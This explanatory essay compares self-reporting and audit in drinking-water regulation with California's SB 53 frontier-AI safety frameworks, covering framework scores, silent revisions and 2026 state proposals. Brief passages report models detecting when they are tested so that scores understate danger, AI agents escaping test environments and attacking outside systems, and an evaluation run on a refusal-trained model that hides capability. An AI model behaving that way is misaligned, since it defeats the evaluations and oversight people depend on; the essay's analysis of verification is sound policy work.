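# Verifying compliance with published standards through self-reporting and regulatory audit

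## How published standards, self-reports and audits fit together

Many governments regulate public services through published standards, self-reporting and audit. A national authority publishes a standard, such as a limit on bacteria in drinking water. The municipalities and water suppliers that run the service measure their own performance against it and report the results, and the authority checks some of those reports. South Africa's Blue Drop programme for municipal drinking water works this way. In September 2025 California enacted a law with a similar structure, SB 53, for the companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Under SB 53, however, each company writes the safety standard it must follow.

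Arrangements of this kind have five steps:

1. Someone publishes a standard.
2. The regulated body measures its own conduct or results against the standard.
3. The regulated body publishes the result, or files it with an authority.
4. An outsider checks the result.
5. Something follows from the check, such as a fine, an order to make repairs or a bad score in public.

Each step limits the ones after it. An auditor cannot repair a vague standard, and a fine does nothing about contamination that nobody measured.

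### A town's water test

Suppose a national standard allows no detectable *E. coli*, a gut bacterium that indicates faecal contamination, in any 100-millilitre sample of drinking water. Each town must take ten samples a month from taps across its network, and at least 97 per cent of the year's samples must be clean.

In one town the operator takes the 120 samples and sends them to a laboratory. Five come back positive, leaving 115 clean samples, or 95.8 per cent, so the town has failed. But at three of the five taps, the operator flushes the pipe, samples again, gets a clean result and records only the second result. The town's annual report therefore shows 118 clean samples out of 120, or 98.3 per cent, which is a pass.

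The following spring, an auditor from the national authority asks the laboratory for its records, which list 123 tests, three more than the town reported. The auditor goes through them date by date and finds that the three missing tests were positive. Comparing reported figures with the underlying records, or with fresh measurements, is called data verification. The authority corrects the town's score, publishes the correction and orders the town to find the source of the contamination.

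The auditor caught this because the laboratory kept a record that the operator did not control. If the operator had drawn all 120 samples from taps close to the treatment works, where the chlorine is strongest, the report would have matched the laboratory's records exactly but still misled its readers. To discover that, someone would have to find out where the taps are or draw water at the far end of the network.

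### An AI model release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines it by computing power, as a model whose training, including later adjustments, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, defines it by performance and includes any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best. A computing threshold is simpler to apply, but it doesn't adjust as the technology changes.

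The same law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a kind the law lists, such as the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

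A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, such as find weaknesses in software. A safety framework ("frontier AI framework" in SB 53) is a developer's published plan for how it will assess and limit catastrophic risk. The developer also publishes a transparency report, often called a system card, with each new model. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must summarise their risk assessments and the results in that report.

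Suppose that such a company has trained a new frontier model. The company has promised in its safety framework to test every model before release for the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. The test consists of 200 questions about laboratory problems. If a model scores 50 per cent or more, the company must add stronger safeguards before release. The new model gets 88 questions right, or 44 per cent. The company publishes a transparency report stating that the model fell below the threshold, and releases the model.

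An outside auditor then reads the test logs. The company tested the public version of the model, which is trained to decline dangerous requests, and it declined 40 of the 200 questions. It answered 88 of the other 160 correctly, or 55 per cent. The model may still be able to answer the questions it declined, and users may find a way round the refusals.

Whether the company broke its framework depends on the wording. If it promised to test a version of the model without refusals, it broke that promise, and the matter could go to the state's Attorney General, who enforces the law, according to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature (2025). If it promised only "appropriate testing", the auditor has found a weak test but probably no breach. Even a test run exactly as promised would not show whether 50 per cent on these 200 questions is near the point at which a model becomes dangerous.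 The auditor in the town did not need to ask the equivalent question about *E. coli*, because that limit is based on long experience in public health.

The auditor in this example is also more hypothetical than the one in the town. Under SB 53, a large developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing each new model, but the law does not require an independent audit.

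### Audit, inspection and evaluation

People often use these words interchangeably, which hides what an outsider has actually checked.

In an audit, someone other than the reporting body examines whether a report is true or a standard was met. Brundage and colleagues define it similarly, as a systematic process in which a qualified party gathers evidence about an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. The auditor in the town was testing the claim that 118 of 120 samples were clean, and worked mostly from documents covering a whole year.

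An inspection is a visit to examine a site directly. At a water treatment works, for example, an inspector checks whether the chlorine pump is running and may take a sample from a tap. Inspectors can catch faults that were never recorded, but they see the works only as it is on the day they visit.

An evaluation is a measurement, such as the laboratory's bacteria test or the 200-question test. Brundage and colleagues use the word broadly, for any activity that measures or analyses an AI system or the organisation operating it, but in most discussion of AI it means a test run on a model. Anyone can carry out an evaluation, including the developer, but a developer cannot audit itself in the sense used here.

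Confusion between audits and evaluations usually arises because auditors can order inspections and evaluations as part of their work. If an AI company hires an outside laboratory to run one evaluation and mentions it in the transparency report, readers learn that an outsider measured something, but not whether anyone checked that the company kept to the rest of its framework. When such work draws on non-public information, the developer can also substantially influence its timing, its scope and what the evaluators publish, according to Brundage and colleagues.

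### Why regulators rely on self-reports

The regulated body already holds the information about its own compliance. The operator of a treatment works, for example, is there every day and knows which pumps have failed. Wainwright (1999), in *Environmental regulation, asymmetric information, and moral hazard*, treats pollution control as an agency problem, in which one party wants a result, another does the work, and the one doing the work may know better how much was done.

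Measuring everything centrally would also cost too much. If the invented country has 1,000 towns, the standard requires 120,000 samples a year. To take them all, a central authority would need staff within reach of every tap, duplicating people the towns already employ. If the towns take the samples and the authority audits one town in twenty, it has to visit only 50. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004), a study of environmental enforcement in the United States, starts from a similar premise about companies, that they can examine their own compliance more cheaply and effectively than regulators can.

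The gap in information is wider with AI because the model, the training records and the test logs are on the developer's computers. Brundage and colleagues point out that public documents rarely give the exact conditions of an evaluation or show whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Some details should stay confidential because criminals could use them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies gain the power to verify their claims. The slogan "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor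 requested before the law passed.

### What the reporter stands to gain

The problem with self-reporting is that the organization writing the report benefits from a favorable one. A favorable report can spare a town a repair order and its mayor bad press, or let an AI company release its product on schedule.

A report can go wrong for reasons other than outright lying, which is perhaps not the most common one. The operator who reports the second sample may sincerely believe that the first was a fluke. A body can also choose favourable places to measure, or do well on whatever the regulator counts and neglect the rest. In Wainwright's model of this last problem, regulators may use a proxy where some aspect of environmental quality is costly to measure, and firms can then get round the rules by exploiting whatever is hard to measure.

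Firms hesitate to look for their own violations because they fear that regulators will use the findings against them, Pfaff and Sanchirico write. To reduce that fear, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lowered its punitive fines for firms that found, promptly disclosed and corrected their own violations, and it cited the resulting cases as a success. Pfaff and Sanchirico compared those cases with violations found through the agency's ordinary enforcement. The typical self-disclosed violation was relatively minor and more likely to be a fault in reporting. This does not prove that firms hid serious violations, since firms that examine themselves may have fewer of them to find. But a large number of voluntary disclosures is poor evidence that a regulator is learning about the most important violations.

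The evidence on motive is thinner for AI and relies on analogy. Bommasani and colleagues draw on the history of the tobacco and oil industries, where companies misrepresented important data while governments were deciding what to do, but they say they do not attribute the same motives to AI companies. Brundage and colleagues describe how a developer competes on speed and capability while also judging whether its own system is too risky to release, and how its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early.

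Even an honest report can contain only what the reporter knows. Bommasani and colleagues think developers cannot fully understand the risks of such a fast-spreading technology on their own. According to Brundage and colleagues, government testers in Britain and the United States have examined models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. These outside checks were useful even if the developers had concealed nothing.

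### Where water and AI differ

How far experience with local bodies applies to AI developers depends on four differences: who writes the standard, how measurable the outcome is, how many organizations the regulator oversees, and whether the regulator or the organization it oversees has more expertise.

The AI company chose both the 200 questions and the 50 per cent, whereas the town had no say in its *E. coli* limit. Staff of the California Assembly, analysing an earlier draft of SB 53, wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans", and that developers only had to explain their approach. Supporters of this design argue that the technology changes too quickly for anyone else to write the rules. One drawback is that a developer with a strict framework makes more promises that it could break than a developer with a loose one.

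A laboratory can count the bacteria in a water sample, and a second laboratory can repeat the test on a fresh sample. Catastrophic risk is harder to measure because it concerns an event that may never happen, and a year without a disaster reveals little about how close one came. Developers therefore measure capabilities instead. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues called the available evaluation techniques "nascent and ad hoc" and cited evidence that models can often detect when they are being tested, in which case a score may understate the danger in ordinary use. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can also make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

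A country may have hundreds or thousands of water suppliers, too many to audit closely every year, and the regulator may not even have a complete list. Most research on enforcement assumes that the regulator can identify everyone it regulates, but Andarge (2020), in *The Role of Information in Policy Implementation*, studies how compliance is affected when it can't. Frontier developers are few enough for a regulator to examine them all, though this also leaves it little to compare each one against. The regulator may still have trouble identifying them, because the legal definition depends on computing power, which the developer knows before anyone else and more accurately. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions, the law requires it to consider whether outsiders could verify who falls under them.

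A small town may employ one or two technicians, while the national authority can call on engineers, chemists and its own laboratories. If the town's figures are wrong because nobody there knew how to sample properly, a good auditor can show them how. An auditor who visits a frontier developer is more likely to need things explained, and the people best able to explain them work for the company under audit.

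## Who writes the standard

The federal limit for arsenic in American drinking water is 10 micrograms per litre. The same limit applies to New York City and to a desert town with a few hundred residents. The EPA, not the city or the town, chose the limit, and adopted it in 2001 after publishing a draft for public comment. A resident with a year of laboratory results can check whether the local supplier met it.

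A national limit can also stay wrong for a long time. The previous limit for arsenic in drinking water, 50 micrograms per liter, dated from 1942 and stayed in force for decades after researchers had linked arsenic in water to cancer. When the EPA finally lowered it, though, the change was easy to see because the limit was a single number.

An AI developer that writes its own safety framework can also revise it, so readers often have to compare two long documents to see what changed. Developers can set different thresholds for the same danger, so a model that needs extra safeguards at one company could be sold without them at another.

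### Enforced self-regulation

John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, proposed something between these two arrangements in *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982). The government would require each company to write its own rules to fit its operations. Outside groups could comment on the rules before an agency approved them or sent them back for being too lax. A compliance group inside the company would do most of the day-to-day enforcement, and government inspectors would mainly check that group's work. If managers overruled the group, its director would have to tell the agency. Breaking an approved rule would be an offence.

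To prevent roof collapses, each American coal mine operator writes a roof control plan suited to the geology of its mine. A federal district manager must approve the plan and any revision before the operator can put it into effect.

Braithwaite thought companies could update their own rules faster than an agency could, and that managers would take rules more seriously if they had written them. He also expected some companies to write rules that helped them evade the spirit of the law. Approving a separate rulebook for every company would also be a lot of work for the agency.

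As in Braithwaite's scheme, current AI laws have the company write the rules, and under SB 53 the state can penalise a large developer that breaks them. But the law leaves out his approval step. A framework takes effect when the developer adopts it, whether or not anyone in government thinks it is strict enough, and the developer does not have to invite public comment first. SB 53 protects whistleblowers inside AI companies, who could do part of the job Braithwaite gave to the compliance director. Unlike the director, who would have had a duty to report, they have to decide to take the risk.

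The burden of approving so many rulebooks is a weaker objection for AI than it was for industry as a whole, since only about a dozen developers have published frameworks. A bigger problem is that an agency might lack the expertise to tell a good biological weapons test from a poor one. It might then approve the poor one, and the developer could point to that approval after an accident. Still, an agency could send back a framework that commits the company only to testing "as appropriate" without needing to understand biology.

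### What the laws ask for

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework that describes how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, chooses safeguards and reviews them before releasing a model. The framework must also cover subjects such as the developer's use of outside assessors, the security of its unreleased models, its internal governance and the risks from using its models inside the company. According to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office, developers must also describe how their frameworks align with recognised risk-management standards.

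None of these requirements specifies where a threshold should be. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, call this a flexible framework and say companies can fill in its requirements as they establish best practices.

Developers must review their frameworks every year. After a material modification, a developer has thirty days to publish the new text with a justification. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers change their frameworks, points out that the law never defines "material modification".

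New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Singer, Bateman and colleagues count New York among the states whose frameworks SB 53 inspired. Like SB 53, the Act requires large developers to write, publish and follow their own frameworks, and to give reasons for any material change.

Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code is more specific than SB 53 about what a framework must cover. Signatories must assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also define measurable levels of risk, decide for themselves which levels to accept, and justify that decision.

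The code requires signatories to assess their frameworks at least every twelve months and to attach a changelog to each update explaining how and why the text changed. They must send updates within five business days to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. They do not need the office's approval before revising their frameworks.

Without an approval requirement, a developer can weaken its standard to avoid applying it to a new model. Suppose that a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores at least 50 per cent on a biology test, and its new model scores 55. The developer could raise the threshold to 60, release the model without the safeguards and publish its reasons within thirty days. The duties to publish and give reasons don't let California refuse the change, whereas a mine operator would need approval before switching to thinner roof supports.

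### How much developers have promised

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI assessed the frameworks that twelve companies published after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. They scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They supported each of the 780 scores with quotations and an explanation so that others could check their judgements.

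Anthropic got the highest overall score, 34 per cent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. Stelling and colleagues accept that low marks may be natural when a young field is judged by the standards of industries with decades of practice. They also made a fairer comparison, with what other AI companies have already promised. For this, they combined the best score that any company had achieved on each criterion into a "peer ceiling".

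Suppose there were only two criteria of equal weight, and one company scored 75 and 0 while another scored 0 and 75. Each would average 37.5, but a company that copied the better half of each framework would score 75, which is the peer ceiling in this example. Across the real criteria, the peer ceiling was 54 per cent, three times the median, so a typical company could have improved its framework a great deal just by copying from competitors.

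The gap was widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The peer ceiling there was 75 per cent and the median 20 per cent, compared with 39 and 17 per cent in risk analysis and evaluation. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas some methods for analysing AI risk have yet to be developed. That seems right, and it means that companies cannot use scientific uncertainty to excuse the weakest parts of many frameworks. For example, seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, which is a long-established practice.

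All twelve scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk they would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, which would make it hard for an auditor to show that a company had broken its commitment.

Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, and a company may do more or less than it writes. They scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and the scoring involved judgement. Their benchmark came from an earlier paper with three of the same authors, so a company with a sensible but different idea of risk management could lose marks. The finding about vague wording depends less on the benchmark than the percentages do, because readers can check the wording themselves.

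### Counting silent revisions

Several of these companies, including Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, have since revised their frameworks. Zhu's study examines how much of a revision a reader could learn from the developer's own account of it, such as a changelog or announcement.

Zhu collected 43 versions of the twelve developers' frameworks, compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments across them. A commitment, in this study, is any statement that binds the developer to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". A change to one is material if it alters at least one of six things:

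- the scope of the commitment
- the threshold or trigger
- who has to act
- the strength of the obligation
- what the developer will disclose
- what follows from a given result

Zhu then checked each material change against the developer's account. For example, if the developer that raised its biology threshold from 50 to 60 per cent wrote in its changelog that the threshold had gone up, the change counts as announced. If it wrote only that it had "revised the biology threshold", the change counts as partially announced, because a reader would not know whether the rule had become stricter or looser. If it did not mention the threshold, the change counts as silent.

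The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the developer's account does not identify. Zhu calculates it in two ways. With *M* for the number of material changes, *P* for those partially announced and *S* for those that are silent:

strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*

lenient rate = *S* / *M*

If a developer makes ten material changes, announces four, partially announces three and leaves out three, its strict rate is 60 per cent and its lenient rate 30 per cent.

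The real figures were close to that. Developers had published an account of eight of the twelve revisions, which together contained 392 material changes. The strict rate was 64 per cent and the lenient rate 30 per cent. Zhu left the other four revisions, all by xAI, out of both rates because xAI had published no account of them.

The result depends partly on how finely one divides a document. If a developer rewrites a section containing five commitments and describes the rewrite in one vague sentence, Zhu's main method counts five partially announced changes. When Zhu counted by section instead, the strict rate fell to 49 per cent and the lenient rate to 20 per cent.

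Zhu also found that, across all twelve revisions, 75 per cent of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. This figure excludes 173 commitments that developers added. Including them lowers the share to about 48 per cent.

Companies were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict measure, 70 per cent of weakened commitments were unannounced, compared with 52 per cent of strengthened ones, and the pattern held in seven of the eight revisions for which the company gave an account of its changes. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up research used to include a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The company deleted that figure, leaving only a substantial acceleration "from historical rates", and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI turned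 a commitment to continue enabling external research and government access into something it could do at its discretion, and did not mention this in any of the twelve items in its changelog.

Zhu does not claim that anyone meant to hide these changes. The people who write a changelog may be more interested in the new parts of a framework. Either way, an auditor who works only from the current text will mistake every silent change for the original promise. Tracking version numbers is not always enough to prevent this. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer replaced a file without giving it a new label, and two of those replacements contained material changes.

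The legal duties to explain revisions may do little about this. The strict rate was 60 per cent for revisions completed before SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and 67 per cent for later ones, although eight revisions are far too few to show what the law caused. A developer can meet a duty to explain why it changed a framework without listing the changes. Zhu proposes that the law require a list that gives the direction of each change. A redline, a copy with every edit marked, would also work. In the one redlined revision Zhu traced, the redline marked all five material changes, but a reader with only the accompanying written accounts would have missed two on the strict measure.

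### The problem with the coding

A model from Anthropic's Claude family made the first coding pass through all 710 commitments in this study, and Claude models also carried out the reliability checks. Zhu reviewed the disputed cases, but no other person coded the changes independently. It is a little awkward that Anthropic's models judged the company's own revisions alongside those of its competitors.

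In one check, two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty items. They agreed closely with Zhu's final codes on which changes were material. On whether the developer had announced a change, agreement was about 0.6 on Krippendorff's alpha, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Most of the disagreement was over whether changes were announced or only partially announced, which affects the strict rate. The effect in the sample was small, as the two models' codes gave strict rates of 52 and 55 per cent, compared with 58 per cent under Zhu's codes. But models from one family could share the same errors, and they were applying rules that Zhu had written. A few independent human coders would be a better test than more models.

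Zhu had no comparison group, so no one knows how these rates compare with those for other regulated documents. The study is good evidence that developers' accounts leave out many material changes, and the individual examples are easy to check, but the exact percentages are less certain.

### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's best-known safety framework, took effect in February 2026 with 86 material changes, the most of any revision. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if it lacked adequate safeguards, and separated its own promises from its recommendations for the whole industry. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

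Anthropic argued that a developer that stopped alone could leave the lead to less careful companies. The argument is serious, and Anthropic made it openly, so Zhu counts the loss of the pause commitment as an announced change. Many smaller changes got less attention. By Zhu's count, Anthropic weakened, removed or relocated 56 commitments, strengthened 4 and added 26. It did not mention 27 of these changes, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might require stronger safeguards. Anthropic has published redlines for five other revisions of the policy, but not for this rewrite.

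It is also unclear how much of the Responsible Scaling Policy California could enforce. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, whose section on revisions follows SB 53 almost word for word. When Anthropic rewrote the policy, it moved its security-audit commitments into a compliance document without explaining why. The framework's changelog covers four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from the portal that hosted them, so outsiders cannot check the changelog against the texts.

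A promise to pause matters most when competitors are close behind, but Anthropic gave up its promise because competitors might otherwise overtake it. If Anthropic was right that keeping such a promise alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage, that is a reason for a rule that applies to every company.

### Why leave it to developers?

California's legislators had already passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required outside safety audits and a way to shut models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 to follow the "trust but verify" approach of Bommasani and colleagues, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

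The case for this approach rests on timing as well as developers' greater expertise. Singer, Bateman and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may entrench ineffective rules, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. Lawmakers can use the evidence that companies disclose under SB 53 to write better rules later. When Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, it made a related argument for disclosure requirements over detailed technical mandates.

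The arsenic limit gives some support to this worry. Lawmakers took decades to correct it, and they would have trouble keeping up with tests for AI models, which can become useless within a year or two as the models improve.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues write that SB 53 should not be "the final chapter". They also leave room for tougher implementation, since one of the choices they identify for California is how detailed frameworks should be. One member of their report's writing group, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, now works for Anthropic, another has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser to the report has since moved to OpenAI. These moves don't make their argument wrong, but they suggest that companies and governments often draw on the same small group of experts.

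Knowing how to build a model does not by itself qualify a company to decide how much danger other people should accept. The operator of a waterworks knows its pumps better than the EPA does, but the EPA sets the limit for arsenic. A state could likewise set the acceptable level of risk and leave the engineering to the companies.

Nobody can yet express the acceptable level of risk as a simple number, including developers, as their scores for risk tolerance show. Developers' knowledge is a good reason to consult them closely about tests and safeguards, but a much weaker reason to let them decide alone what counts as safe enough.

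### California's proposal for state standards

In November 2026, Governor Newsom's administration proposed taking standard-setting away from AI developers. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says the state, "not companies themselves", should set baseline standards for all AI companies. California's Government Operations Agency prepared the recommendations with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. The recommendations followed a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped test environments and attacked outside systems.

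The standards would cover safety, security and transparency, and would refer to national and international standards, as Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports. That could spare California from inventing everything itself. State-licensed private verifiers would turn the standards into test procedures, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. If the wording were vague, for example requiring only "adequate" protection against biological misuse, the verifiers would end up making most of the decisions that developers make now.

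Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, supports binding minimum standards and calls them urgent because AI systems may soon do most of the work of developing their successors. He adds that the state's report comments favourably on draft standards by a group called Guidelight AI Standards. Wiblin is campaigning for the plan, and many people would dispute his forecast of how fast AI will progress, but the case for a common minimum does not depend on that forecast. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies judge their own risks relative to those of competitors, which could allow all of them to lower their standards together, but a company could not use this comparison to lower a minimum set by the state.

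Some developers may now accept this. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough* reports. He also wanted the government to be able to block models it considered unsafe. The proposal goes well beyond the disclosure rules Anthropic endorsed in 2025 and would bring back something close to Braithwaite's prior approval, although for models rather than rulebooks.

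California's recommendations have no legal force until the Legislature acts. In late November, Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). On 1 December, he said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*). He did not name the lawmakers, and legislators could not propose new bills until they returned on 7 December.

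Two senators had already announced plans. Jerry McNerney's proposal is closer to state-set standards, since it would establish AI safety standards and require safety evaluations. Josh Becker announced a Frontier AI Safety Act in October, before the recommendations came out. It would require major developers to devote a fixed percentage of their research spending to safety, report the amount and undergo independent verification, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026). A spending requirement is easier to write than a safety threshold, but a company could meet the requirement and still release a dangerous model.

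Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has called the recommendations "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to put "robust standards" into law. He may also have to decide whether to call a special session of the Legislature. Newsom has said that a law passed in a special session could take effect immediately, but Wiblin says it would take effect about three months after the session ends. Wiblin also says that an ordinary law passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028 unless two-thirds of both houses voted to make it urgent.

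## How local bodies measure and report their own performance

A town cannot set its own limit for lead in drinking water, but its staff choose which taps to sample, fill the bottles and often calculate the final figure. Any of these steps can give a misleading picture of whether the town met the limit, even if the laboratory makes no mistakes.

### From the tap to the published figure

The supplier first decides where to sample. For lead, a rule may require it to test the riskiest buildings, such as houses connected to the water main by a lead pipe. Three suppliers could fail to follow this rule for different reasons and still file identical reports. One has lost its records of those pipes and cannot comply. Another has the records but carelessly tests whichever houses are closest. The third deliberately picks houses with copper pipes in order to deceive.

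The time of day also affects how much lead a sample contains, because water picks up more lead the longer it stands in a pipe. A bottle filled first thing in the morning will usually contain more than one filled after the family has showered.

Staff then decide which samples count. The rules exclude some for good reasons, such as arriving at the laboratory too late. But if staff look for faults only in the bad results, the remaining results will look better, even if every fault they find is real.

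The supplier next reduces the remaining results to one number, and its choice of number can hide a problem. If a tap has 2 parts per billion (ppb) of lead for 51 weeks and 100 ppb for one week, its average for the year is about 4 ppb, so anyone reading only the average would miss the one-week spike.

Finally, the supplier files or publishes the result. It may copy a number wrongly, send it late or send nothing. In *Beyond Violations*, a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, Poli, Couleau and colleagues (2026) argue that anyone judging compliance should start with this step. They ask first whether a supplier reported at all, then whether it took enough samples, and only then whether the samples exceeded a limit. Otherwise, a supplier that files nothing appears compliant because it has no recorded violations.

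Equipment or training can help a town that is unable to measure properly, and reminders and routine checks can help a careless one. Neither will do much about deceit, which calls for records that the town does not control. The cause of a wrong figure is rarely clear from the figure itself. In *Observations on Compliance and Enforcement in EPA's Drinking Water Program* (1991), officials from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, testified that operators' mistakes were probably hiding some violations and that some water suppliers had falsified data or manipulated tests. Counts of deceit include only the cases that are caught, and a few years later EPA drinking water officials requested a nationwide audit because they were worried that falsified data were going undetected.

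### India's reliability grades

India gave cities a way to report that they could not measure something well. In 2006 its Ministry of Urban Development began developing common measures for city services. According to the ministry's *Handbook of Service Level Benchmarking*, the group that drafted them included the national institute of chartered accountants. It also included the municipal commissioners of five cities, among them Pune and Kolkata, so people who would have to report the figures helped define them.

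The ministry adopted these Service Level Benchmarks in 2008. They are 28 indicators covering water supply, sewage, solid waste and storm drains. The water indicators include the share of households with a connection, the hours of supply each day and the litres supplied per person. Each has a target, such as 24 hours of supply a day or 135 litres per person. The handbook also defines each indicator and specifies how and how often to measure it, so that cities use the same rule for whether a shared standpipe counts as a household connection, for example.

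Each figure comes with a reliability grade from A to D, based on how the city obtained it. The grade is useful for figures such as non-revenue water, the share of a city's water that leaks away, gets stolen or otherwise earns no income. If a city puts 100 million litres a day into its pipes and bills customers for 60 million, its non-revenue water is 40 per cent. A city with good meters can measure both quantities, but a city without them might estimate the first from the size of its pumps and the hours they run. If the pumps are worn and deliver only 90 million litres, the correct figure is 33 per cent, almost seven percentage points lower. Readers can see from the low grade that the reported figure may contain an error like this.

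A city grades its own data as part of the self-report, so it can overrate them. But unlike most reporting systems, this one gives an honest engineer an alternative to leaving a blank or inventing a precise number.

The Ministry of Urban Development published its first collection of results, for 2008–09, in the *Service Level Benchmarking Databook* (2010). Data quality remained a weakness of the scheme. Many municipalities lacked skilled staff and technical knowledge, and without enough working meters they could only roughly estimate some of the most important indicators.

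India's Finance Commission, which recommends how to divide tax revenue between levels of government, gave cities a financial reason to publish by attaching conditions to part of its grants to them for 2010–15. One condition was that municipalities use the benchmarks to announce their service-level targets for the following year. An official answer in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, described publishing both current service levels and targets as mandatory for municipalities. For 2015–20 the next commission made some grants depend on cities measuring and publishing their service levels every year.

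A city could meet the condition by announcing that it supplied water for four hours a day and hoped to reach five, even if it never did. This removed one reason to lie, since a city that admitted to four hours satisfied the condition just as well as one that claimed twenty. But the condition gave cities little reason to buy the meters that would raise their grade from D to A.

Bad data do more damage when the size of a grant depends on them. In the United States, the EPA used a survey to decide how much money each state should get for replacing lead pipes. The agency's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, concluded in *Inadequate Execution of the 7th DWINSA Lead Service Line Questionnaire* (2024) that the survey data were flawed.

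### Diluting a bad month

American water suppliers test their own water and send the results to their state. The state decides whether a supplier has broken a federal rule and reports violations to the EPA every three months. Suppliers must also give customers an annual water quality report, and Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022) estimate that this kind of disclosure reduced violations by about a third.

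Some suppliers found a legal way to keep violations out of these reports. Until 2016, a supplier that took at least 40 samples a month broke the Total Coliform Rule if more than 5 per cent of them contained coliforms, bacteria whose presence suggests that more harmful organisms may have got into the water.

Suppose a water supplier has to take 50 samples in a month and three come back positive. That is 6 per cent, which is above the 5 per cent limit and therefore a violation. Before the month ends, the supplier takes ten more samples at taps where it expects no trouble, and all ten are clean. It now has three positives out of 60, or exactly 5 per cent, so it complies even though the water is no cleaner.

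In *Sampling Out*, Bennear, Jessoe and Olmstead (2009) used monthly data from more than 500 Massachusetts water systems between 1993 and 2003 to examine whether systems took extra samples to avoid violations. They found that the systems most likely to avoid a violation this way were also the most likely to take extra samples. The extra samples kept a significant number of violations out of the records.

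Extra testing can be useful. An operator who finds coliforms has a good reason to take more samples, to learn how far the contamination has spread, and some of the suppliers in the study may have been doing that. A supplier that decided in January to take 60 samples every month would also know more about its water than one that took 50. The problem is deciding how many samples to take after seeing some of the results. A regulator could remove the temptation to do this by fixing in advance the number and location of the samples that count towards compliance, and treating the rest as useful information.

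The EPA has since changed what happens after a month of poor test results. The Washington State Department of Health tells its suppliers that certain results now trigger an assessment of the whole system, from water source to sampling point, which the supplier must report on within 30 days. For larger suppliers, one trigger is still more than 5 per cent positive samples, so ten extra clean samples could still spare a supplier the assessment. But these suppliers have less to fear from reporting honestly, because exceeding 5 per cent is no longer a violation in itself.

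Health-based coliform violations fell as soon as the new rule took effect, largely because the EPA had changed the definition of a violation. Anyone comparing violations before and after 2016 could easily mistake the drop for an improvement in water quality.

### Violations that never reached the EPA

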